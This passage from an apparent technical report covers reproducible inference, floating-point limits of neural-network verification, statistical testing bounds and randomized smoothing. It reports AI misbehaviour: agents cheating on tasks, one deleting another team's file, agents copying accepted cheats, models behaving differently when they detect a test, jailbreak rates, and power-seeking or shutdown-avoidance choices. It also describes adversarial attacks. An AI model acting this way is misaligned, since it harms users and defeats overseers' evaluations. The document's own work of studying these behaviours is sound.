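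With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical, but these kernels are slower. When Thinking Machines Lab timed a smaller model, it produced 1,000 short replies in 26 seconds with standard kernels, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written by the developers of the SGLang server software, reports a slowdown of 34 percent for their version, compared with 61.5 percent for the Thinking Machines version.

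The slowdown can be much larger. Zhao and colleagues found that one step of text generation for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with their own system. Their system processes each prompt separately, then pads every later batch with dummy entries to a fixed size, so that it can keep using most of the standard kernels and they always add in the same order.

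According to *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for reproducible output can cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56 percent, which may be why operators mostly reserve such output for debugging and verification. The paper proposes a system that generates text with fast kernels, checks it against a reproducible computation and rolls back the text if the two differ. *BlockLock* (2026) describes another method, which keeps the standard kernels but guarantees identical results only between runs with the same batch size.

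The open-source servers vLLM and SGLang both offer a reproducible mode. vLLM's is still in beta, according to its documentation page *Batch Invariance*. SGLang's is off by default and can also reproduce sampled text for a given seed, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*.

These modes work better for some models than for others. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared token scores bit by bit while varying the batch, how the server split the prompt, and its reuse of earlier results. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores matched in all 784 comparisons under vLLM's reproducible mode. With Gemma 3 4B, they matched in only 209 to 447 of the 784 under each of the four reproducible configurations of vLLM and SGLang. vLLM's list of tested models includes Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. A mismatch in the scores often leaves the text unchanged, and Qin and colleagues do not consider every mismatch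 a bug.

The server Vosti has been proved deterministic, which means that the same prompt and the same initial state of the random number generator always give identical scores, to the last bit, at each position in the output. The proof is about 65,000 lines long, and the engine is about 14,000. The proof covers one fixed configuration and depends on assumptions about how the compiler and the GPU behave. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's reproducible mode, but more slowly than SGLang's reproducible mode and both servers' default modes.

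### The verified network and the running network

Some verifiers assume exact real numbers, while others account for rounding but assume a particular order of additions. Szász and colleagues proved that bounds computed for one order may not contain the result of another. The bounds are correct if the running system always uses the same order and the verifier follows that order and the same rounding rules. If the order is unknown or varies, the bounds are not guaranteed to be correct. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not reliably give the worst case.

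Their experiments with planted behaviour show how much the two networks can differ. One classifier, running on a GPU, recognised 98 percent of handwritten digits when it received them in batches of ten, but 0.1 percent when it received them one at a time. Every verifier detected the problem in that classifier, but all of them missed it in a classifier that reacted to the precision of the arithmetic and in another that reacted to a few rare orders of addition, although none of the eight environments in the experiment used those orders.

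Verified claims can also be false for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used a verifier that checks whether any small change to an image can alter its label. They adjusted the brightness of images until the verifier only just ruled out such a change, then searched for one that did alter the label on the running network. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. For 32 small colour photographs, they succeeded between 6 and 25 times, depending on which of five methods the software used to compute the same layers.

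Those images were deliberately close to the limit. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false guarantees on unmodified test images, using three normally trained classifiers and the usual sizes of change, and found none. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, with little loss of accuracy, and found false guarantees for 24, 204 and 370 test images. The verifier used exact fractions and had been formally verified, so the errors came entirely from the networks' arithmetic. For an honest developer, the gap is probably small in most cases, but a proof about real numbers doesn't show how large it is.

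A correct proof and a genuine counterexample can also exist for the same question, because the output a program computes for a network can differ from the output of the network's real-number function. In the annual competition for verifiers, most tools prove properties of the real-number function. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers judge counterexamples by running the network in one particular program.

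### Closing the gap

The easiest remedy for rounding errors is a safety margin. Engineers could verify a classifier for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and claim robustness only up to 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this does not guarantee robustness, because nobody has shown that the rounding errors are smaller than the margin.

Murray's method calculates how large the margin has to be. Let the lead be the difference between the score of the chosen label and that of another label, and suppose that a change of size ε in the image can alter the lead by at most Lε. In exact arithmetic, the label is safe if the lead is greater than Lε. Murray requires, for every other label,

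lead > Lε + E₁ + E₂

where E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error for the image itself, and E₂ is one for all images within distance ε. Both rest on a standard result about sums of n products. Apart from a minute term for numbers near zero, the rounding error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, in whatever order the computer adds them. Here u is the largest relative error of a single operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic. For 512 products, the factor is about 0.003 percent. The guarantee therefore survives changes in batch size without special kernels, as long as the hardware rounds each operation in the standard way.

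However, fewer images then pass the check. The share with a guarantee fell only from 95.7 to 95.5 percent for handwritten digits, but from 46 to 19 percent for small colour photographs. Measuring the actual rounding errors with a 64-bit copy of the network raised the share for photographs to 33 percent.

In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹, the factor for 512 products is 28 percent, and Murray's method certified nothing. This is a problem for language models, which often run in 16-bit formats, as did both models in Qin and colleagues' tests. The comparison is not exact, because kernels for such models may add the products in 32 bits, as Vosti's do.

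Another option is to analyse the network as an ordinary computer program, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the tool ESBMC in its basic configuration solved 162 of 912 problems and ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC solved 371 but gave wrong answers to 121.

Reproducible kernels also help here, because they let a verifier follow the exact order of additions in the running system. The proof then applies only to that configuration, and a new GPU or a software update can invalidate it. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the problem, since sums of integers are exact in any order unless a sum grows too large for the format. Jia and Rinard suggest building networks this way, but they note that researchers have studied the training and verification of such networks much less.

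### Repeatable answers can still be wrong

Reproducible output is most useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the refund agent pays $140 without approval. If the engineers saved the full conversation and the random seed, and the server was running in a reproducible mode that supports their model, they can rerun the case and see the same payment call. They can also change one sentence of the prompt and know that any difference in the reply comes from that change. Without reproducible output, the agent may instead ask a harmless question about the receipt during the rerun. The engineers might then conclude that the system cannot make the payment, when the reply changed only because the rerun was processed in a different batch.

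An auditor with different hardware can't expect bit-for-bit identical results. The protocol in *TAO* (2025) accepts any result within error limits calculated for each operation. If two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation, which takes little computation to check.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Qin and colleagues point out that a server that gave every token a score of zero and always returned the same token would satisfy their definition of determinism. An auditor who sends a reproducible refund agent the same complaint 1,000 times with the same seed gets the same result every time, and learns no more about how it handles other complaints than the first run showed.

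## Testing by repeated sampling

To estimate how often the refund agent overpays, an auditor can send it many complaints chosen at random from the kind it will receive in use. The auditor doesn't need a model of the agent. The auditor runs n conversations, counts the overpayments and calculates how high the probability of overpayment could still be, given that count.

### What a clean record proves

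Suppose the agent breaks the $100 rule with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others. The probability that n conversations pass without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such luck is exactly 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Ten clean conversations give a bound of 26 percent, and 100 give a bound of 3 percent. The auditor needs 2,995 clean conversations to support a failure probability below one in a thousand, and about 3 million to support one below one in a million.

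The "95 percent" describes the procedure, which gives a bound below the true value of p at most one time in twenty, whatever that value is. It is not the probability that p is below the bound for this particular agent, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe before the test. An auditor who began by treating every value of p as equally likely would get almost the same number, while one who already suspected a rare fault would get a different one.

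A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. The auditor has to fix n in advance and count every batch. Suppose p is one in a thousand, and the engineers run batches of 2,995 conversations until one has no violations, making changes between batches that have no effect. Each batch has a 5 percent chance of having no violations, so after 14 batches it is more likely than not that at least one will have had none.

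The formula does not depend on the number of weights or possible conversations. Three thousand tests without a failure give the same bound for a short price list as for a language model with a trillion weights, whether or not anyone understands how the model works. This is the main advantage of testing over formal verifiers, which time out on some small image classifiers.

However, testing depends on conditions that a proof does not need. The test conversations must come from the same distribution as the real ones, so distribution shift can invalidate the bound. The agent must also stay the same after the test. A model that detects a test may behave differently in use, so its test results are weaker evidence of how it will behave there.

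The 3/n bound also assumes that testers notice every violation. This is easy for the $100 rule, because a program can compare the payment log with the list of approvals, but harder for a rule such as "never mislead a customer". For the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute used a language model to find cheating in records of other models' work. The institute improved this monitor several times but still treats its counts as lower bounds, since it may miss some cases. If a monitor catches only 80 percent of violations, a clean record supports a bound of about 3.75/n instead of 3/n.

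### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined whether testing could show that life-critical software, such as an aircraft's flight controls, fails less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, showing this would take about 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would still take more than 300 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that such reliability cannot be measured in practice.

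They also considered having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, but this does not reduce the testing needed. If two versions each fail once in 30,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. But showing that they are independent at that level would take as much testing as showing the reliability directly.

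The refund agent is easier to test because it can talk to simulated customers. If a conversation takes 30 seconds and the shop runs 1,000 at a time, 3 million conversations take about a day. However, the bound then applies only to the kind of messages the simulator writes.

Driverless cars are harder to test because much of the evidence has to come from real roads. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far the cars would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars more than twelve years of driving day and night. If the cars' death rate were about the same as the human one, estimating it to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

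Those distances seemed out of reach in 2016. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had logged 271.3 million miles with no human driver. In March, the company reported driving more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026), so it should have passed 275 million in early July.

That does not complete the RAND test, which allows no deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant comparison. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injury or worse, a category that includes deaths. If one of them was fatal, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The RAND target is also a national average for all roads, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in the areas where it operates.

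The miles do support strong conclusions about more frequent events. Waymo's cars had three crashes with serious injury or worse in 271.3 million miles, while average drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 over that distance. That is 0.01 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, and the upper end of the 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate is only about 0.03. Crashes with any injury were 82 percent less frequent than for human drivers. An independent study of about 50 million miles, covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

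A count of zero can be weak evidence of safety if the expected number was small. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes Waymo's figures for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 5.4 million miles without a serious-injury crash. Typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 such crashes over that distance, so a car no safer than they are would still have had a 30 percent chance of none. In Austin, Waymo's cars drove 21 million miles without one. Typical human drivers would have had about 3.6, and the chance of none at that rate is only 3 percent.

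All these figures pool many versions of Waymo's software. The company defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research, because splitting the miles would leave too few for each version. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much the service has reduced crashes so far. A newly installed version has driven far fewer miles, and Waymo relies on separate pre-release checks to assess it.

### Many runs on few scenarios

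The formula for a clean record counts independent tests, and 3,000 runs on the same complaint do not qualify.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Minh Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, and left a chess engine within its reach. The model used the engine in all 20 runs. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, and the model used the engine in none of five runs. The first 20 runs measured the model's response to one wording, so it would be a mistake to treat them as independent tests of its honesty and conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that its cheating rate is above 86 percent. Hoang also doubts that using the engine in those runs was cheating, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability.

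The same problem affects larger evaluations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan scores each of the 20 models by averaging its cheating rates in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios use 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, agents have to free up space in a shared file store, and one agent deleted a large file that another team was still using.

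The scores range from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap too wide to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. An agent would score 0.8 percent, as GPT-6.2 Astra did, if it cheated in one fifth of its runs on one scenario and never in the other 24, so replacing a single scenario could have changed that score to zero or doubled it.

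Suppose a model never cheated in 25 scenarios with five runs each. If all 125 runs were independent, the upper bound on its cheating rate would be 2.4 percent. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, there are only 25 independent tests, and the bound is 11 percent. If it also behaves the same way throughout an environment, there are only 11 independent tests, and the bound is 24 percent. All three bounds also assume that Gray Swan's scenarios are a random sample of the tasks that matter to the user.

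When a test does find failures, the error of the average has two parts. With m scenarios and k runs of each,

variance of the average = (B + W/k) / m

where B is the variance of the failure probability between scenarios, and W is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs reduce only W/k. Suppose the refund agent always fails on two of 25 types of complaint and never on the others. Its failure rate is 8 percent, and the standard error is 5.4 percentage points however often the auditor repeats each complaint. An auditor who made 25,000 runs and treated them as independent would report a standard error of 0.17 points, about 30 times too small.

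*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), by Evan Miller of Anthropic, applied a standard method from survey statistics to language models. Miller recommended that developers publish a standard error with every score, and that they group questions that share a source, such as a reading passage, when calculating it. On some popular tests, the grouped standard error was more than three times the ungrouped one. To compare two models, Miller advised averaging the differences between their scores on each question, which reduces the noise from questions that are hard for both.

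These standard errors are unreliable when the failure rate is close to zero. An agent with no failures in 25 scenarios has an estimated standard error of zero, which would imply certainty about its failure rate. In that case, the right figure to report is the exact upper bound of 11 percent.

Failures in use can be dependent even if the tests were independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated in 94 percent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they could see, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

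If the shop's agents can read each other's case notes, testing one agent alone could give a failure probability that is far too low. The auditor has to run the whole team many times instead and count each team run as one test.

### Once in k attempts, or every time

Developers often report whether a model solves a task at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. A business that relies on an agent usually cares whether it succeeds in all k attempts, which researchers write as pass^k. For a single task with success probability s and independent attempts, the two are

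pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ and pass^k = sᵏ

With s = 0.9 and k = 8, the agent almost certainly succeeds at least once, but it succeeds all eight times in only 43 percent of cases. The chance of at least one success is the right measure for a mathematician who can check every proposed proof and needs only one that works. The refund agent should be judged by the chance that every attempt succeeds, because each of its decisions affects a customer. τ-bench, a 2024 test in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, made this stricter measure widely known. GPT-4o, then among the best models, passed all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter of the shop tasks.

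An auditor can't calculate pass^k for a set of tasks from the average success rate alone. If an agent has s = 0.9 on every task, its score for eight attempts is 43 percent. If it has s = 1 on half the tasks and 0.8 on the rest, the average is still 0.9, but the score is 58 percent. The auditor has to repeat each task to tell these agents apart, so repetition is useful here in a way that it isn't when the aim is to cover more situations.

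An attacker needs to succeed only once. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons from GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4 percent chance of breaking its safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

### Estimating failures that the tests did not produce

If n tests produce no failures, they cannot distinguish between failure probabilities far below 1/n. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Several methods try to get more information from the same number of runs.

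Importance splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose the refund agent uses greedy decoding, and its engineers can measure how close each conversation came to an unapproved payment. Their measure is the gap between the agent's score for the payment call and its score for the action it chose. They draw 1,000 conversations and keep the 100 that came closest. They copy these until they have 1,000 again, then reword the copies at random, rejecting any change that leaves a conversation further from a payment than all of the 100 they kept. The random changes must also reflect how often customers write such messages. The engineers then keep the closest 100 of the new set and repeat the process until the conversations end in an unapproved payment.

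If this takes six rounds, and one conversation in ten survives each round, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. Under ideal conditions, the standard error is about 23 percent of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million conversations to be as precise, while this method needs 6,000, plus those used for the rewording.

The method depends on a score that rises gradually as the agent gets closer to failure. If the agent overpays only when a message contains one odd phrase, and part of the phrase brings it no closer to overpaying, the rounds make no progress toward failure and the estimate may be far too low.

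Wu and Hilton tested two other approaches on small language models with one, two and four layers. They asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice on random text of a certain kind. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was then limited to 65,536 runs.

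The first approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare token, then corrects for oversampling them. If the test messages contain a risky phrase 1,000 times as often as real messages do, each failure with that phrase counts as a thousandth of a failure. The second approach uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, without needing to explain what they mean. It splits the activations for each input into a part that favours the rare token and a remainder, then combines each part with every remainder. A thousand inputs give a million combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations in which the rare token scores highest.

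Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) examines systematic errors in both. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest tokens, and then it gives an estimate of zero. Recombining activations wrongly treats the two parts as independent and tends to overestimate the probability. Wu and Hilton also adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An auditor of a real system could not do this, because the true probability is what the auditor is trying to estimate.

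Parulekar and Liu applied importance splitting to the activations instead of the text. Since activations vary continuously, the program can follow a gradient towards the failure while staying close to values the model normally produces. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the best earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. An auditor looking for catastrophic failures might prefer it for that reason.

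Their estimates depend on a fitted description of the model's usual activations, and would be biased if it fit extreme values poorly. All these experiments also examined only a single output token from a model with at most four layers. A model making an unapproved payment would produce many tokens, possibly after a long conversation.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies much larger models, versions of Anthropic's Claude. A question can have a small probability of producing a harmful answer even if the answer seen in the test was harmless. Testers can often calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities, without waiting for a harmful answer to appear. The riskiest question in a large deployment will probably be more likely to produce a harmful answer than the riskiest one in a small test, and the paper's method forecasts how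 much more likely.

For each question, the method converts the probability p of the harmful answer into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for the riskiest questions this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has −log p = 20, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10. Each tenfold increase in the number of questions then halves −log p, so the forecast is 5 for 10,000 questions and 2.5 for 100,000. The value of p for the riskiest question therefore rises from two in a billion among 100 questions to 0.005 percent among 1,000, 0.7 percent among 10,000 and 8 percent among 100,000.

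The team tried this on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated questions for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts for the worst question were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when they used 900 questions to make forecasts for 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off.

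The extreme-value method, which fits a line to the highest scores, produced forecasts that were too low 34 percent of the time. Errors in this direction are the dangerous ones. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time. The gap was wider for forecasts of how many questions would exceed a given risk, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the extreme-value method and between 3.3 and 4 for the bell curve.

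In most of these tests, the harmful answer was one fixed sentence or keyword, whose probability takes little computation to calculate. Real harmful instructions can take many forms, so the researchers also sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for 10,000 questions. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst question would produce a harmful answer more than half the time. Results were similar for another failure, in which a model given one of 100,000 job descriptions chooses to gain power or avoid being shut down. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, so they may not reflect what a model would do as an agent.

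The shop could use this method on 1,000 test complaints without a violation to estimate how risky the worst of next month's 100,000 will be. The clean record alone only supports a failure probability below 0.3 percent, which still allows up to 300 overpayments. But the forecast is an extrapolation without a guarantee, and ten unusual test complaints can change the slope of the whole line. Jones and colleagues checked the method only up to a thousandfold increase, with test and deployment questions from the same source, whereas customers who learn which complaints get paid will start to write more of them.

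## Random noise as a defence and as a proof method

Engineers sometimes add randomness on purpose. Suppose the refund agent asks for a photo of the damaged item, and an image classifier labels each photo "damaged" or "intact". A customer could alter a photo of an intact lamp so that the classifier labels it "damaged", even though the change is too small for anyone to notice. Researchers call such an image an adversarial example. By adding noise, engineers can prove that no alteration below a certain size changes the label. But noise can also make a weak classifier look robust, because it interferes with the attacks that testers use.

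### How randomized smoothing works

The standard method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the photo and add Gaussian noise to each, which means adding a random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and take the most common label.
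3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the majority label stays the same for every alteration smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 1 could turn one value from black to white, or change 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness levels each.

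The proof treats the noisy copies as a cloud of points centred on the photo. Altering the photo by a distance r moves the cloud by r without changing its shape. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how much the vote can change. The worst possible classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, and for that classifier the probability of the original label falls from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

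In the example, the lowest possible probability of the majority label falls from 99 percent to 91 percent for r = 0.5, to 63 percent for r = 1, and to 50 percent at r = 1.16. This bound holds for every classifier with the same p, so the majority label cannot change within a distance of 1.16. The formula cannot be improved without more information, because for any longer move, some classifier with the same p changes its majority label.

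The proof uses only p, so it holds for a network of any size and design. Certifying a network requires running it but not knowing its weights. This is why smoothing worked on full-size photos in 2019, when no other method of certification did. Smoothing reduces accuracy because the classifier has to recognise noisy images. On ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories, the version with σ = 0.25 labelled 67 percent of the test photos correctly, and 49 percent both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1, it labelled 44 percent correctly, and 12 percent both correctly and with a radius of at least 3.

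A certificate shows only that a label is stable, so smoothing may certify a wrong label, such as "crack" for a shadow.

### What limits the radius

As with a clean test record, agreement among all n copies supports only the claim that p is at least α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the largest radius that the method can certify is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000 and 1.91 for 100,000. The same limits apply even to a classifier that gives every image the same label, whose true radius is infinite. Certifying the radius of 1.16 in the example takes at least 688 copies, all with the same label.

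When an attacker may change every pixel by a small amount, a fixed radius R allows smaller changes per pixel in images with more pixels. If each of d values changes by ε, the total distance is ε√d, so R allows a change of only R/√d per value. The radius of 1.16 allows a change of about 5 brightness levels out of 255 per value in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, but less than one level in an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

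Other kinds of noise do not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the limit per value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for any noise drawn independently from the same distribution for each value. According to *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), no smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct label can avoid the problem. One method that collects more information about the classifier gives larger radii but is 100 times slower.

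The problem is smaller if the extra pixels only show the same scene in more detail. Cohen and his co-authors point out that a larger image remains recognisable under stronger noise. If an image has four times as many pixels in each direction, a classifier can average blocks of 16 pixels, which cuts the noise to a quarter. It can therefore tolerate a σ four times as large. The radius grows by the same factor as √d, so the limit per value stays about the same.

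### The same defences with fixed noise

If noise protects a classifier by making it unpredictable, using the same noise every time should remove the protection. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues tested this in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories. They attacked three randomized defences, each with and without a fixed random seed, using projected gradient descent, a standard method that alters an image in many small steps towards a wrong label.

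For smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once the vote included around five noisy copies. The two versions of a second defence, which adds noise and then uses a trained model to move the image back towards typical images, also gave nearly identical results. The third, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of network that many image generators use. Under attack, it labelled 67 percent of images correctly with one fixed noise pattern, 83 percent when it alternated between two, and 88 percent in its original form, which three patterns were enough to match. Most of the protection therefore came from averaging or from cleaning the image, although DiffPure gained some from varying its noise.

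Randomness can help an attacker, who can submit the same image repeatedly until the classifier makes a mistake. Lucas and colleagues call this the Nag Factor, after research on children who keep asking until their parents give in. As with pass^k, a classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on an image has only a 37 percent chance of being right on all of 100 independent attempts. In their experiment, the accuracy of randomized smoothing fell as the number of attempts rose, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. With a fixed seed, repeating the image did not help the attacker.

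With a fixed seed, over many such images, the classifier is permanently wrong on about 1 percent instead of occasionally wrong on all of them. An attacker with 100 different images may therefore do as well as before. The shop can stop simple repetition without a fixed seed by keeping the first verdict on each claim.

Randomness also makes testing harder. An attack that follows gradients may fail because the classifier is robust, or because noise keeps changing the attack's direction. Testers can check a deterministic defence directly by trying a grid of alterations along a few directions and seeing whether the gradient attack misses any that work. Lucas and colleagues did this for k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. One run of the gradient attack found 63 percent of the images known to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95 percent. On an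 undefended classifier, the figures were 92 and 98 percent. The defence had mainly made adversarial examples harder for gradient attacks to find.

### Random changes before classification

Many defences rotate, rescale or otherwise change each image at random before classifying it. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found that most of these defences are weaker than they seemed. Earlier attackers averaged the gradient over many random changes at every step, and experts assumed that this was necessary. Gao and colleagues attacked five published defences without this averaging, using smaller steps or more of them where needed, and succeeded on 96 to 100 percent of images. The attack works because the randomness averages out over many steps.

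When a defence uses more randomness, the classifier has to learn to tolerate the random changes, or it will misclassify too many ordinary images. But the better it tolerates them, the less they hinder the attacker.

Gao and colleagues show this with a classifier that uses a boundary at 0 to separate two groups of numbers, centred on −1 and +1, each with standard deviation 1. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, and the attacker may move each number by a fixed amount. The table gives the results of their formulas when the noise has standard deviation 1 and the attacker can move each number by 0.5.

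| Version | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 69% | 82% |
| Random noise added | 71% | 61% | 86% |
| Boundary moved to suit the noise | 76% | 64% | 84% |
| Moved boundary and a vote over many noisy copies | 84% | 69% | 82% |

With the noise, the classifier gives fewer correct answers under attack than it did without the defence. The last column, the usual measure of robustness in this work, still shows an improvement because it leaves out the inputs that the noise had already made the classifier get wrong. Moving the boundary and taking a vote restore the accuracy and remove this apparent gain.

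The same thing happened with real images. BaRT, a defence that combines several random transformations, made attacks harder at first. After the researchers trained the classifier on transformed images, its accuracy rose above 90 percent, and the attacks succeeded almost every time.

Gao and colleagues found that training a smoothed classifier on noisy images made attacks on it more successful, which seems to conflict with the advice to train this way. However, their attacker could change every pixel value by 8 brightness levels, which in an image of 224 by 224 pixels amounts to a distance of up to 12. This is far beyond the largest radius that 100,000 copies can certify at σ = 0.5. Training on noise raises p and so enlarges the certified radius, but it gives no guarantee against much larger changes. In a blog post, *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, the same researchers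 say that randomized defences can hinder attackers who have little access to the model, but that smoothing is the only one that helps against attackers who know it fully, because it can certify individual decisions.

### The ideal vote and the answer a user gets

Smoothing gives a proof that depends on noise, while the tests with fixed seeds suggest that unpredictable noise adds little protection. Both results are correct, because the certificate applies to a majority vote over all possible noise, which always gives the same label for the same photo. The random copies only estimate the result of that vote, much as a poll estimates the result of an election.

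A deployed system returns such an estimate, which can be wrong even inside the certified radius. Suppose a customer alters the photo in the example by a distance of 1.1, just short of the limit of 1.16. In the worst case, only 55 percent of noisy copies get the right label. The ideal vote is still right, but a vote over 100 copies is wrong about 13 percent of the time. A customer who can try ten times has about a 76 percent chance of getting the wrong label at least once.

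Cohen and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the system abstain when the vote is close. With two labels, 100 copies and α = 0.001, it gives an answer only if at least 67 copies agree. It would then abstain on the altered photo about 99 percent of the time and almost never return the wrong label. The attacker can still force it to abstain, so the shop needs staff to handle those cases. Even without an attack, the system abstained on 12 percent of ImageNet photos with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000, both at σ = 0.25.

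Fixing the seed keeps the outcome the same between attempts, but it invalidates the certificate. Lucas and colleagues explain that an attacker who knows the noise can look for an alteration that changes the vote among those particular copies without changing the ideal vote. They could not exploit this with their own attacks once the vote included five copies, although a better attack might succeed.

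### Certificates for language models

Text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise, because a word cannot change by 0.01. Most methods hide random words instead. Suppose a message has n words, each copy shows s of them, and an attacker replaces d words. A copy that shows none of the replaced words is the same as it was before the attack. The share of copies that show at least one is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s)

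where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The attack can change the probability of a label by at most Δ. With two labels, the majority is therefore safe if p − Δ is above one half. For a message of 100 words and five replacements, each copy may show at most 12 words, even if all copies get the same label. Few rules about refunds can be applied to a message with 88 percent of its words missing.

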